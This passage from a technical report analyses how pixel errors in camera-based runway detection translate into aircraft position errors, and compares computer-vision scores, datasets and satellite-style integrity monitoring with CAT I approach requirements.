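In the previous section's example, an error of 1 m in a range measured by a satellite receiver moved the height by at most 0.64 m. A camera measures directions instead of distances, so the position error caused by a one-pixel error grows with distance from the runway. With the camera used below, a one-pixel error shifts the estimated position sideways by 12 cm at the CAT I decision height and by 68 cm at 5 km, where it can also change the estimated distance to the runway by 68 m.

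### From image to position

*From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026) describes an Airbus pipeline trained on more than a million images from real approaches, starting about 6 km from the threshold. The pipeline's main steps are typical of the field.

At long range, the runway fills only a small part of the image, so the software usually crops the image around it first. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) notes that this crop has to come from the full-resolution image. If the software then shrinks the crop to a quarter of its width to suit the network, an error of one pixel in the shrunken crop equals an error of four camera pixels. All figures below are in camera pixels.

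A network then predicts the keypoints, usually the four runway corners. Valentin and colleagues' network scores a coarse grid of locations for each corner and averages the locations, weighted by score, so its prediction can lie between two pixels. It also outputs a standard deviation for each coordinate.

Perspective-n-point (PnP) calculates a pose from the corners. The solver starts from a trial pose, calculates where the corners would appear from there, and adjusts the pose until the squared distances between these corners and the ones the network predicted are as small as possible. It gives less weight to corners with a large stated uncertainty.

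Finally, a Kalman filter combines successive positions with a model of the aircraft's motion. *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2024) tested this on one recorded approach. It used measurements at least a second apart because errors in images taken closer together were too strongly correlated. The filter halved the uncertainty in each direction. The stated uncertainty was still correct for each direction separately, but no longer for all three together.

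In *A vision-based control solution for autonomous approach and landing of an airliner*, Kraïem, Cassaro and colleagues convert the position estimated from camera images into the deviation signals that an ILS receiver would produce, so that an already certified autopilot can follow them.

### The camera model

The examples below use the simulated camera and runway of Beyer Bruvik and colleagues. The camera has a 25 mm lens and 4,000 × 3,000 pixels, each 3.4 µm wide, which makes the focal length f about 7,350 pixels. The runway is 50 m wide and 3 km long.

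In the pinhole model, light travels from a runway corner to the sensor in a straight line through a single point. If the camera looks level along the runway, a corner X metres to its right, Y metres below it and Z metres ahead appears at

u = f X / Z  and  v = f Y / Z

where u counts pixels to the right of the image centre and v counts pixels below it. If the camera points elsewhere, the model first rotates X, Y and Z into the camera's own axes.

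The Jacobian H contains the derivatives of these formulas, which give the number of pixels a corner moves when the camera moves by one metre:

| | Camera moves 1 m right | 1 m down | 1 m forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in u | −f/Z | 0 | f X/Z² |
| Change in v | 0 | −f/Z | f Y/Z² |

At 2 km from the threshold on a 3-degree path, the camera is about 120 m above the runway. Moving one metre sideways shifts a near corner of the runway by 3.7 pixels in the image, while moving one metre forward shifts it by only 0.05 pixels sideways and 0.22 pixels down. The image therefore contains little information about range.

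Four corners give H eight rows, two for each corner. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the pixel errors, the covariance of the position is approximately

(HᵀΣ⁻¹H)⁻¹

The expression in brackets adds up the information from all the measurements. A measurement contributes more if it responds strongly to movement (large entries in H) and has little noise (small entries in Σ). Inverting the sum gives the covariance matrix of the position estimate. The square roots of its diagonal entries are the standard deviations of the position, and the other entries show which errors occur together.

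The formula assumes that the projection is close to linear around the estimated position. In their 2024 simulations, Valentin and colleagues compared the formula with two slower methods that draw hundreds of samples. With Gaussian noise, all three gave similar results, and the formula took 0.4 milliseconds while the other two took 50 or more. The formula failed when a quarter of the pixel errors came from a Gaussian three times as wide as that of the rest. All three methods underestimated the uncertainty when the corner errors were correlated but Σ treated them as independent.

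### One pixel in metres

Solving u = f X / Z for X gives a sideways position error of Z/f metres per pixel, which grows in proportion to distance. At 2 km, with f = 7,350 pixels, the error is 2,000/7,350, or 0.27 m per pixel.

The simplest way to find the range is from the apparent width of the runway, w = f W / Z, where W is the true width. At 2 km, the near end is 184 pixels wide. The derivative of w with respect to Z is −f W / Z², so an error of one pixel in the width changes the range by

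Z² / (f W)

or 11 m at 2 km. The square appears because distance matters twice. A more distant runway covers fewer pixels, so one pixel is a larger fraction of its width, and the same fraction of a longer range is more metres.

The next table assumes a 3-degree path that crosses the threshold at a height of 15 m.

| Distance to threshold | Height | Runway width in the image | Sideways error per pixel | Range error per pixel of width | Shift from 0.1° of attitude error |
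|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 m | 277 m | 74 px | 0.68 m | 68 m | 8.7 m |
| 4,000 m | 225 m | 92 px | 0.54 m | 44 m | 7.0 m |
| 3,000 m | 172 m | 123 px | 0.41 m | 24 m | 5.2 m |
| 2,000 m | 120 m | 184 px | 0.27 m | 11 m | 3.5 m |
| 1,000 m | 67 m | 368 px | 0.14 m | 2.7 m | 1.7 m |
| **860 m (decision height)** | **60 m** | **428 px** | **0.12 m** | **2.0 m** | **1.5 m** |
| 500 m | 41 m | 735 px | 0.07 m | 0.7 m | 0.9 m |
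| 200 m | 25 m | 1,838 px | 0.03 m | 0.1 m | 0.3 m |
| 0 m | 15 m | near corners out of view | | | |

The improvement stops shortly before the threshold. At 92 m, the near end of the runway is as wide as the whole image. If the aircraft points 5 degrees into a crosswind, one of the near corners leaves the image at about 140 m. According to *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (2026), a solver that relies only on keypoints then loses its redundancy or fails. The paper's proposed design also predicts the lines along the runway, because part of a line may still be visible when its end is not.

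### The shallow view

From a 3-degree path, the camera sees the runway almost edge-on. At 2 km, the 3 km runway is only 264 pixels tall in the image. One pixel of height corresponds to 4.5 m along the runway at the near end and 28 m at the far end, where the runway is only 74 pixels wide.

If the attitude is known, the far corners provide only about 14 per cent of the information about sideways position. They are necessary when the solver must also estimate attitude, because full pose has six unknowns and the two near corners supply only four measurements.

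The camera's view of the runway gets worse when the aircraft is below the normal approach path. At low altitude, small pixel errors have much larger effects on the estimated position. Valentin and colleagues found that standard solvers can typically find the aircraft's pose if it is at least 1 degree above the runway, as seen from the ground.

### Position and attitude

Suppose the runway threshold appears 13 pixels lower than expected at 2 km. The aircraft may be 3.5 m higher than expected, or its nose may be 0.1 degrees higher. The threshold alone is not enough to tell which. Sideways offset and yaw, the direction the nose points, are ambiguous in the same way.

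A pitch change of 0.1 degrees moves both ends of the runway by 13 pixels. A climb of 3.5 m also moves the near end by 13 pixels, but it moves the far end by only 5. The solver therefore has to separate height from pitch using the 8-pixel difference at the far end.

Sideways offset is also hard to distinguish from roll. When the aircraft moves sideways, the near end of the runway shifts more than the far end, so the runway looks slanted. Rolling the aircraft produces the same slant. The only other sign of roll is the tilt of the two short runway ends, which at 2 km determines roll to no better than about 0.4 degrees.

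The next table shows the standard deviations that the covariance formula gives for independent errors of one pixel in every corner coordinate.

| | Sideways | Height | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km, full pose | 4.9 m | 8.3 m | 90 m |
| 5 km, attitude known | 0.41 m | 2.0 m | 39 m |
| 2 km, full pose | 0.97 m | 1.4 m | 15 m |
| 2 km, attitude known | 0.18 m | 0.60 m | 10 m |
| 860 m, full pose | 0.25 m | 0.29 m | 2.8 m |
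| 860 m, attitude known | 0.08 m | 0.19 m | 2.6 m |

The protection levels of Beyer Bruvik and colleagues differ even more, by about a factor of ten, because a known attitude also leaves more spare measurements for finding a misplaced corner. The solver of Klushyn and colleagues can take the attitude from the aircraft's inertial reference system, which tracks rotation with gyroscopes, and then needs only two corners.

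However, these gains assume that the supplied attitude is exact. If the pitch is wrong by 0.1 degrees at 2 km, a least-squares fit to all four corners puts the aircraft 8.4 m too high and 77 m too far away. These errors exceed the 3.5 m obtained by multiplying the distance by the pitch error in radians, because the solver also adjusts the position to fit the shift of the far end. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues likewise identify pitch and along-track distance as hard to separate in a head-on view.

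In this example, the four corners alone determine the pitch to about 0.014 degrees, so an inertial pitch measurement improves the height only if it is more accurate than that. Inertial roll can be less accurate, because an error of 0.1 degrees shifts the position by only 0.2 m. It therefore makes more sense for the solver to treat the inertial attitude as another measurement with its own uncertainty than to treat it as exact.

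An error shared by all four corners acts like an attitude error. If the network places every corner one pixel too low, a full-pose solver adjusts its pitch estimate and the position hardly changes. A solver with a fixed attitude can only adjust its position estimate, which makes the height wrong by 0.66 m at 2 km. Valentin and colleagues report that real corner errors are sometimes correlated in this way.

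### Errors that do not come from the network

Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, ran a standard PnP solver on 1,000 images from the runway dataset LARDv2. The median position error was about 200 m with corners from a neural network and about 70 m, or 2.2 per cent of the distance, with the ground-truth corners. Even a network that reproduced the ground-truth corners exactly would therefore have left about a third of the median error. That remaining error must come from the labels, the camera model, the runway coordinates or the solver.

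Klushyn and colleagues found a related effect on real flights, where the stated uncertainties fitted the actual errors well in the image but less well after conversion to metres. One cause was the linear approximation, which is poor at long range. The other was the covariance formula, which treats the camera's internal calibration and its mounting as exact.

The size of these errors follows from the same geometry:

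- **Calibration:** Range is proportional to focal length, so a focal length that is wrong by 0.1 per cent makes the range wrong by 2 m at 2 km.
- **Mounting:** A camera that sits 0.1 degrees off its documented angle shifts the whole image by 13 pixels. If the attitude comes from the inertial system, this has the same effect as an attitude error. A full-pose solver absorbs it, because it finds the direction of the camera from the image.
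- **Latency:** At 70 m/s, the aircraft travels 7 m in a tenth of a second but descends only 0.4 m. A mismatch between the image and the attitude data can do more damage. If the aircraft is pitching at 1 degree per second, attitude data a tenth of a second old are wrong by 0.1 degrees. Kraïem and colleagues describe a filter from the European-Japanese VISION project that compensates for the processing delay using the camera's trigger signal.
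- **Runway database:** If the published coordinates shift the whole runway by 1 m, the position shifts by 1 m at every distance. An error in the width is worse. If the runway is 51 m wide and the database gives 50 m, the range calculated from the width is about 40 m too short at 2 km. If the far end is 3 m higher than the database states, a full-pose solver overestimates the height above the threshold by about 2 m.

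Mounting and database errors are the same in every image of an approach, so a filter cannot average them out. Database errors also affect every aircraft that uses the same data.

### Comparison with the CAT I limits

If pixel errors were Gaussian, independent and one pixel in size, multiplying the full-pose standard deviations by the SBAS factor of 5.33 would give rough bounds to compare with the alert limits of 40 m horizontally and 10 to 35 m vertically. The height bound is 44 m at 5 km, which exceeds even the 35 m limit, but it falls to 7 m at 2 km and 1.5 m at the decision height. The sideways bound is 26 m at 5 km and shrinks quickly as the aircraft approaches. Ordinary pixel noise is therefore manageable for most of the final descent. A pitch error of 0.1 degrees is a greater concern because at 2 km it could use up 8.4 m of a 10 m vertical limit.

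The bound on range error looks much worse. It is 81 m at 2 km and falls to the 40 m horizontal alert limit only about 1.4 km from the threshold. That limit applies equally to sideways and along-track errors, so read literally, it would rule out the camera until the aircraft is that close.

That reading is too strict on a straight descent. The autopilot corrects the aircraft's deviation from the path, and on a 3-degree path a range error of 40 m changes the calculated deviation by only 2.1 m. The range and height errors also tend to cancel, because when the solver overestimates the range, it usually overestimates the height too, which moves the estimate roughly along the path. With the attitude known, the standard deviation at 2 km is 0.60 m for the height error but only 0.18 m for the calculated deviation.

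Attitude errors cancel less completely. The pitch error of 0.1 degrees still leaves a deviation of 4.4 m, or about 0.1 degrees measured from the point where the path meets the runway. According to *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing*, an article from Airbus research unit Acubed, even a deviation that size is large when the full glideslope range is only ±0.7 degrees.

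Along-track error matters more in the flare, when the aircraft raises its nose just before touchdown to slow the descent. The pilot does this on a CAT I approach, but an automatic landing system has to time it. If the system relied on distance alone, a range error of 70 m would make the flare a second early or late, and the aircraft descends 3.7 m in that time. When the aircraft crosses the threshold, the near corners of the runway have left the image and the far corners are 3 km ahead, so a one-pixel error in the width again shifts the range estimate by 24 m. An attitude error of 0.1 degrees shifts the height estimate by 5 m, when the aircraft has only 15 m left to descend.

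Designers therefore add other references. In *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues simulated landings of a light aircraft and switched from the corners to the painted aiming-point markings for the last 20 m before the runway. They took the height from a barometer because the camera's estimates were less reliable. Klushyn and colleagues' filter can combine the camera with other sensors, including a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly.

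## Computer vision scores compared with navigation requirements

Papers on runway detection seldom report errors in metres. Most use scores from general object detection, which measure how well predicted shapes match the real ones on average over many images. Approach requirements limit rare errors in the aircraft's estimated position during a single approach, so a good score is only weak evidence that a system meets them.

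### The usual scores

Intersection over union (IoU) compares the box that a network draws around the runway with the true box. It is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no overlap.

Average precision (AP) measures performance on a whole test set. The evaluator chooses an IoU threshold, often 0.5, above which a box counts as correct, and ranks all boxes by the network's confidence. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of boxes up to that point that are correct, and recall is the share of real runways those boxes have found. AP is the area under the precision-recall curve. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over object classes and usually also over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

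A detector's score depends heavily on the threshold. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector that scored 0.967 at a threshold of 0.50, 0.812 at 0.75 and 0.697 on average. A threshold of 0.50 is so lenient that a box twice as wide as the runway just passes, although a solver that calculated range from that width would put the aircraft at half its true distance.

For keypoints, papers report the mean pixel error, which is the average distance in the image between predicted and true points. The physical distance that one pixel represents depends on the camera. LARD 2.0 images are 1,024 pixels wide, and its example scenario has a 60-degree field of view. At 5 km, one pixel then corresponds to 5.6 m sideways, compared with 0.68 m for the camera in the previous section. The mean pixel error also excludes errors made by the solver that calculates position from the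 keypoints. According to *Integrity of Visual Navigation* (2022), the position can be badly wrong even with good keypoints if the optimisation fails to converge.

The mean pose error is the average distance in metres between the calculated and true positions, sometimes with a separate figure for orientation. It is the computer vision score closest to a navigation requirement, but it combines errors in three directions into one figure. At 2 km, one-pixel noise gave standard deviations of 15 m in range and 1.4 m in height, so doubling the height error would increase the combined figure by only about 1 per cent.

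### Equal means, unequal risks

Suppose two detectors both have a mean vertical error of 1.6 m. Detector A has Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 2 m. Detector B has a mean error of 1.5 m in 995 images out of 1,000. In the other five, it places corners on the wrong object and the height is wrong by 21.5 m.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean vertical error | 1.6 m | 1.6 m |
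| 95% vertical error | 3.9 m | 3.8 m |
| Share of errors beyond 10 m | 6 in 10 million | 5 in 1,000 |

Detector B exceeds the 10 m alert limit almost 9,000 times as often as detector A, but its 95 per cent error is lower. Both detectors meet the strictest CAT I accuracy requirement of 4 m.

A dangerous position error can also occur when the overlap score is high. At 5 km, the runway from the previous section is 74 pixels wide and 153 pixels tall. If the network places each of the two near corners one pixel too far inward, the predicted box is two pixels too narrow. The IoU is 0.97 and the mean pixel error is half a pixel, but a solver that estimates the full pose puts the aircraft 118 m too far away and 11 m too high. These errors exceed the horizontal alert limit of 40 m and the strictest vertical limit of 10 m. They partly cancel relative to the approach path, but the aircraft still appears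 about 4 m above it, so the autopilot would steer too low.

A network that made this error in every image at 5 km could still have a perfect mAP, because an IoU of 0.97 is above even the strictest threshold. With the same IoU at the decision height, the near end could be 12 pixels too narrow, but the height error would be only 2 m.

IoU can also be too strict. In the usual pipeline, the box only determines where the software crops the image, so a loose box that contains the whole runway may do no harm. A tight box that cuts off a corner removes information that the later stages need. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes how detection errors affect the corner and pose estimates.

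### What a vision paper would have to report

AP combines missed runways and false detections in one score, although they affect navigation differently. If the detector misses the runway and the system reports no position, the crew loses a service, which affects availability or continuity. The crew may receive a wrong position without an alert when the detector confidently marks a taxiway as the runway, which affects integrity.

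AP also hardly penalises wrong boxes with low confidence. Bougacha and colleagues' detector produced 80,002 boxes on test images with 61,788 labelled runways, so at least 18,000 boxes were duplicates or did not match a labelled runway. An aircraft system would need a fixed confidence threshold, and its developer would have to count the wrong boxes above it. Because the dataset has only one class, "runway", the score does not measure whether a detector distinguishes the assigned runway from a parallel one.

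The following results would correspond to the navigation parameters:

| Navigation parameter | What to report | Nearest usual score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% error in metres, separately for each direction and distance | Mean pixel or pose error |
| Integrity risk | Share of approaches with an error beyond the alert limit and no alert in time | None; precision is loosely related |
| Continuity risk | Share of approaches on which the system stops after a normal start, with false alarms listed separately | None; recall is loosely related |
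| Time-to-alert | Longest time from the start of an out-of-tolerance error to the alert, including processing | Images processed per second |
| Availability | Share of approaches on which the system is usable throughout | Recall |

In object detection, a false positive is a box where there is no runway, whereas a false alarm in navigation is an alert while the position is still good enough to use.

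### The Stanford diagram

Satellite navigation already has a type of plot that shows several of these results at once. Stanford WADGPS Lab's *WAAS Precision Approach Metrics*, a web page from the late 1990s, uses it for tests of WAAS, the US SBAS. The horizontal axis shows the actual position error and the vertical axis shows the protection level. The plot is divided into square bins 0.125 m wide, and the colour of each bin shows the number of position estimates in it on a logarithmic scale, so a few bad estimates remain visible among thousands of good ones.

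The diagonal marks where error and protection level are equal. A horizontal and a vertical line mark the alert limit. Points above the horizontal line show when the system was unavailable. Below it, points to the left of the diagonal show normal operation and points to the right show misleading information, which is hazardous if they are also beyond the vertical line.

The Stanford laboratory knew the actual error because its antenna stood at a surveyed position. Its vertical results met the requirements of the time with 99.671 per cent availability. A camera developer would need a similarly independent reference on board the aircraft, accurate to well within the alert limit, and a protection level for every image. Networks that predict a standard deviation for each corner are already a starting point for calculating that protection level.

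In *The Stanford – ESA Integrity Diagram*, Tossaint, Samson and colleagues (2006) explain that the ordinary Stanford diagram can hide a satellite whose error exceeds its bound, because well-bounded satellites can compensate for it and make the combined position look safe. They therefore calculated the error and protection level for every combination of four or more satellites. On one day in the Canary Islands, the ordinary diagram for a test version of Europe's SBAS contained no misleading points, but the one with all combinations contained a huge number.

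The same check would take little computation for a camera. With the attitude known, two corners are enough to compute a position, so four corners give only eleven usable combinations per image. Tossaint and colleagues also coloured the misleading points by time, which shows whether they came from one event or several. A vision paper could colour its own misleading points by landing approach.

### LARD: many images, no approaches

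The best-known public dataset for this task is Landing Approach Runway Detection (LARD), which Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) built mainly from Google Earth images. The training set has 14,433 synthetic images of 32 runways. The test set has 2,221 synthetic images of 79 runways and 103 hand-labelled real images from landing videos. The labels are the pixel coordinates of the four runway corners. The main task covers only fully visible runways in clear daylight, although some of the real images are edge cases.

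The second version, from Bougacha and colleagues, has about 110,000 synthetic images from three virtual globes and two flight simulators. It covers 260 airports, many with several runways, at distances from 6 km to 280 m. The labels also include whether the aircraft is within the permitted approach cone of each visible runway. The researchers corrected the runway coordinates separately for each image source, because the coordinates in the open database they started from were typically wrong by a few metres. They used different airports for training and testing.

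Both versions are useful for finding runways and corners, but neither is enough to evaluate a navigation system. The synthetic images include the camera position, so a researcher can calculate errors in metres. The real images include only an approximate time to landing and lack distance and camera data, so a researcher can calculate errors only in pixels.

The second version contains no bad weather or night scenes, and its images are separate snapshots. For each runway and image source, the generator drew 30 random poses, evenly spread over the permitted ranges. Beyond 4.5 km, these include banks of up to 30 degrees. An average over such poses does not show how often an error would occur in service, and measuring the time-to-alert requires a sequence of images. However, the generator accepts recorded flight paths, so it could produce complete approaches.

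### PASS: the data for an integrity study, without the result

*PASS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator designed for integrity research. The simulator moves a virtual aircraft along a prescribed approach and records synchronised images from two cameras 1 m apart, measurements from simulated gyroscopes and accelerometers, and the aircraft's true position and orientation relative to the runway. It also stores the coordinates of the runway corners and edges, so a researcher can calculate the true pixel error of any detector at every moment of the approach.

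In the simulator, the user can change the light or weather, or let birds cover part of the runway, while keeping the flight path the same. The user can also inject faults. Shifting the runway in the database but not in the image creates a map error of known size, and changing only the stored camera angle simulates a mounting error.

PASS does not calculate a protection level or an integrity risk. Researchers have to supply the detector, error bound and monitor. So far, the simulator mainly covers straight approaches and leaves out touchdown. Zhu and colleagues state that its data cannot replace validation with real flights.

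### Two sets of results in metres

Beyer Bruvik and colleagues calculated protection levels for simulated corners with one pixel of noise. They did not test them against an alert limit, but the CAT I limits give a rough comparison at 2 km:

| | Along-track | Sideways and height |
|---|---|---|
| Full pose | over 700 m | 24 to 52 m |
| Attitude known | below 140 m | about 2.5 m sideways, 6 m in height |
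| CAT I alert limit | 40 m | 40 m sideways, 10 to 35 m in height |

For the same noise, the height error with full pose has a standard deviation of only 1.4 m. Most points in a Stanford diagram would therefore lie far above the diagonal, with small errors and very large protection levels. The system would be safe under the assumed fault model but unavailable. At 1 km from the threshold, increasing the number of keypoints from four to 20 reduced the along-track protection level from over 400 m to about 32 m. These figures use an integrity budget of 10⁻⁵, which is 50 times looser than the CAT I value, so the protection levels would be larger under the CAT I requirement.

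The researchers plan to validate the method on real LARD images, which could help them estimate how often a network misplaces a corner. But without reference positions, they cannot confirm a bound in metres.

Zhu and colleagues measured position errors but had no protection levels. They ran two open-source programs that estimate motion from images and inertial data, VINS-Fusion and ORB-SLAM3, on the last 15 to 30 seconds of simulated approaches to three airports. Each run began with the exact position and orientation, and with a velocity taken from the true motion. After 30 seconds, the mean position error was between 20 and 41 m with VINS-Fusion and between 3 and 19 m with ORB-SLAM3, depending on the airport. Zhu and colleagues did not intend to test compliance. The errors combine all three directions, so they do not correspond directly to either alert limit.

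One ORB-SLAM3 run stopped before the end, and the researchers left it out of the mean error. That is reasonable for an average, but in a navigation test the interruption would count as a loss of continuity.

### Why the approach is the unit to count

Suppose a detector is dangerously wrong in one image out of 1,000. If the errors occur in isolated images, an average approach (1,500 images at ten a second) contains one or two errors. Each lasts a tenth of a second, far less than the 6-second time-to-alert, and a filter can suppress much of its effect.

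The same per-image rate could also mean that the detector works perfectly on 999 approaches and is wrong from start to finish on the thousandth, perhaps because low sun makes a taxiway look like the runway. Without an alert, the integrity risk is 10⁻³ per approach, which is 5,000 times the CAT I limit.

Images from one approach share the same runway, light, camera mounting and database, so 1,500 of them may provide little more evidence about a persistent fault than a single image. Ducoffe and colleagues limited their training set to about 450 images per runway, partly because thousands would have been too similar. The 72 runs in Zhu and colleagues' experiment were repetitions and overlapping sections of three approaches.

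A test should assign one outcome to each complete approach: usable throughout, unavailable at the start, interrupted, or hazardously misleading. An approach with 600 dangerous images counts as one integrity failure, and so does an approach with 60 if the error lasts longer than the time-to-alert. Approaches to the same runway in the same light are not fully independent. ICAO does not allow good conditions to offset dangerous ones, so the test should also count results separately for each runway and type of visibility.

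## The case for carrying satellite-style fault detection over to cameras

A runway corner in an image limits where the aircraft can be, much as a range to a satellite does. The corner's ground coordinates are in a published database, its measured location in the image contains some noise, and four corners provide more measurements than are needed to compute a position. Researchers at Stanford University and Airbus therefore argue that RAIM, the consistency check used in satellite receivers, also works for cameras. If the network puts one corner in the wrong place, no aircraft position fits all four, and the fault can be detected from the size of the misfit. The same mathematics gives a limit on the position error that an undetected fault can cause.

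Satellite-style fault detection is appealing partly because it doesn't require anyone to explain how the network works. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues assume only that the network outputs a location and an uncertainty for each keypoint, whatever its architecture. The check also doesn't rely on the network to detect its own errors, because the runway's surveyed shape provides an independent standard. Valentin and colleagues warn that a network may output a small uncertainty for a badly wrong corner when an image differs from its training data.

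### Testing whether four corners fit one runway

Valentin and colleagues trained their network on 10,093 images from LARD, the public runway dataset, and validated it on another 1,261. The training score penalises an error more heavily if the network predicted a small standard deviation for it, but also penalises large standard deviations. The network therefore scores best when its predicted uncertainties match its actual errors.

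The researchers built three versions on standard image-recognition networks. Their mean errors, measured in pixels of a 224 × 224 crop, were 0.80, 0.65 and 0.50, compared with 1.46, 2.50 and 10.59 when the same networks had a conventional output layer. If the runway is too large for the crop, the software first halves the resolution of the original image until the runway fits. With the camera from the earlier examples, the runway is 264 pixels tall at 2 km, so one pixel in the crop would be two camera pixels wide.

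To check an image, the software fits a pose to the four predicted corners and calculates where the corners would appear from that pose. It divides each difference by the stated standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. Four corners have eight coordinates and a full pose has six unknowns, so without a fault the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The probability that noise alone produces a sum of at least s is then e^(−s/2). A sum of 6 occurs in 5 per cent of good images and is no cause for alarm. A sum of 30 occurs in three out of ten million, so the software should reject the image. (The printed algorithm has the rule the wrong way round and would reject the best fits, but the paper's text describes the test correctly.)

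On the validation images, the sums closely followed the theoretical distribution. In one image, the network had placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. When the researchers simulated this fault in all the images, the sums were clearly separate from the normal ones.

The agreement with theory is encouraging, but the researchers split the LARD training images at random, so most validation images probably show runways that the network had already seen from other positions. Even on these images, the network was slightly overconfident, and the researchers suggest increasing its standard deviations by about 20 per cent for safety-critical use.

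### Bounding the faults that the test misses

A test that detects most faults does not by itself give the crew a protection level. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues calculate a protection level in five steps. The following paragraphs apply those steps to their simulated camera, using four corners, one pixel of noise and unknown attitude.

They begin with a list of fault hypotheses. A faulty corner may be wrong in both image coordinates by any amount. The researchers assume that each corner is faulty with a probability of 10⁻⁴, independently of the others, so the probability of exactly one faulty corner is about 4×10⁻⁴. The healthy corners must still be sufficient to calculate the pose:

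2 × (number of keypoints − number of faults) ≥ number of unknowns

With four corners and six unknowns, the method can cover only one fault at a time.

The second step, whitening, divides every pixel error by its standard deviation. If the designer knows how the errors are correlated, a matrix calculation also removes the correlation. The measurements then have the same form as in a satellite receiver, z = Hx + v + f, where every component of the noise v has a standard deviation of one.

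A satellite fault makes a range too long or too short, but a corner can move in any direction in the image. For each corner and each position axis, the algorithm finds the worst-case direction, which causes the largest position error for a given residual. The slope g is the ratio of position error to residual in that direction. Its square equals the position variance without that corner minus the variance with all four, so g is large when the other three corners determine the position poorly.

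The fourth step finds the missed-detection boundary. The researchers allow a false-alarm probability of 10⁻⁵, which sets the threshold for the length of the residual at τ = 4.80. They split an integrity budget of 10⁻⁵ equally between noise and faults, so the test may miss a fault with a probability of up to 5×10⁻⁶ / 4×10⁻⁴, or about 1.2 per cent. A fault that contributes a residual of λ = 6.96 is missed with that probability.

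The protection level for each axis combines the two parts:

PL = (largest g) × λ + k × σ

σ is the standard deviation of the position along that axis, and k = 4.57 is the Gaussian multiplier for the noise budget. At 2 km, g is about 95 m along the track and σ is about 15 m, which gives 95 × 6.96 + 4.57 × 15, or about 730 m. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues report a value above 700 m. More than nine-tenths of the 730 m comes from the possible fault, so reducing σ would not lower the total much unless it also reduced g.

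### Why one misplaced corner can do so much damage

With eight measurements and six unknowns, the software can check only two things. When the camera looks along the runway, the software checks, to a close approximation, whether the widths of the near and far ends fit a runway of the known length and whether the two ends are parallel in the image.

Suppose the network places a near corner one pixel too far inward at 2 km. The near end of the runway then looks too narrow, as it would from farther away. One pixel of width corresponds to 11 m of range at the near end and 68 m at the far end, so least squares gives the near end far more weight. The estimated position therefore moves back by almost the full 11 m, while the residual grows by only 0.11. In this linear model, the corner would have to be 62 pixels off, a third of the runway's width in the image, to reach the missed-detection boundary.

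The 184 m fault, by contrast, is hard to detect. From 2 km, this camera can determine the runway's length from the two widths only to within about 97 m (one standard deviation), so the fault is less than two standard deviations and the test would almost always miss it. However, the fault would change the estimated height by only about 3.4 m, because most of the shift goes into the solver's pitch estimate. The clear separation that Valentin and colleagues found therefore depends on distance, camera and noise, and a high detection rate matters less than a small slope.

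This fault also moves two corners at once, so the protection level for four corners and unknown attitude doesn't cover it. The researchers assume that corner faults are independent, which would make such pairs very rare, but a network that mistakes a painted marking for the runway end will probably misplace both corners.

With four corners, the software also can't identify which one is faulty, so it can only reject the whole image. Any three corners have six coordinates, just enough to determine six unknowns, so the fit becomes perfect whichever corner the software leaves out.

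### The same calculation with the CAT I budget

Applying the CAT I budget of 2×10⁻⁷ per approach to a single image, in place of the researchers' 10⁻⁵, would raise k from 4.57 to 5.33 and lower the permitted missed-detection probability from 1.2×10⁻² to 2.5×10⁻⁴.

The smaller budget also makes double faults matter. Under the assumed fault probability, two or more of the four corners are faulty with a probability of 6×10⁻⁸, which was negligible before but is now 30 per cent of the total. The algorithm subtracts this amount first. That leaves k = 5.39, a missed-detection probability of 1.8×10⁻⁴ and λ = 8.30. Both terms of the protection level grow by 18 to 19 per cent:

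| At 2 km, one pixel of noise | Published, budget 10⁻⁵ | Recalculated, budget 2×10⁻⁷ | CAT I alert limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pose, along-track | over 700 m | over 830 m | 40 m |
| Full pose, sideways | 24 m | 29 m | 40 m |
| Full pose, height | 52 m | 62 m | 10 to 35 m |
| Attitude known, along-track | below 140 m | below 165 m | 40 m |
| Attitude known, sideways | about 2.5 m | about 3 m | 40 m |
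| Attitude known, height | about 6 m | about 7 m | 10 to 35 m |

The paper gives the sideways and vertical values for full pose as a range, 24 to 52 m. The geometry implies that the sideways value is the lower one.

With full pose estimation, the height bound exceeds even the lenient 35 m limit. A bound on deviation from the approach path would be smaller because range and height errors partly cancel. For a 3-degree path that crosses the threshold at a height of 15 m, it would be about 30 m, which is below the 35 m limit but far above the 10 m one. *Integrity of Visual Navigation*, a survey by researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), lists the 10 m limit for CAT I.

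Protection levels are proportional to pixel noise, so the full-pose height bound would meet the 35 m limit with noise of 0.56 pixels and the 10 m limit with 0.16 pixels. Valentin and colleagues' network typically predicts a standard deviation of about one pixel in the crop. If that equals two pixels of the simulated camera, every value in the table doubles.

If the attitude is known, the sideways and height bounds are well within the limits. But the calculation treats the attitude as exact, and its list of faults contains only misplaced corners. A pitch error of 0.1 degrees causes a height error of 8.4 m, which exceeds the recalculated bound of 7 m, and the residual test would miss it in about 4 per cent of images. A designer who relies on known attitude therefore has to add attitude faults to the list or monitor them elsewhere. The camera is of little use for this monitoring because its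 protection levels for roll and yaw remain above 4 degrees, although the level for pitch is below 0.5 degrees.

The assumed fault probability also has an upper limit. If each corner were faulty with a probability of 1.8×10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁴, double faults alone would use up the whole CAT I budget, and no finite protection level would exist for four corners and unknown attitude. Even at 10⁻⁴, none would exist if the designer divided the budget among 25 separate occasions during the approach, as the ARAIM user algorithm does, because each occasion would get only 8×10⁻⁹, less than the 6×10⁻⁸ needed for double faults.

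### More keypoints

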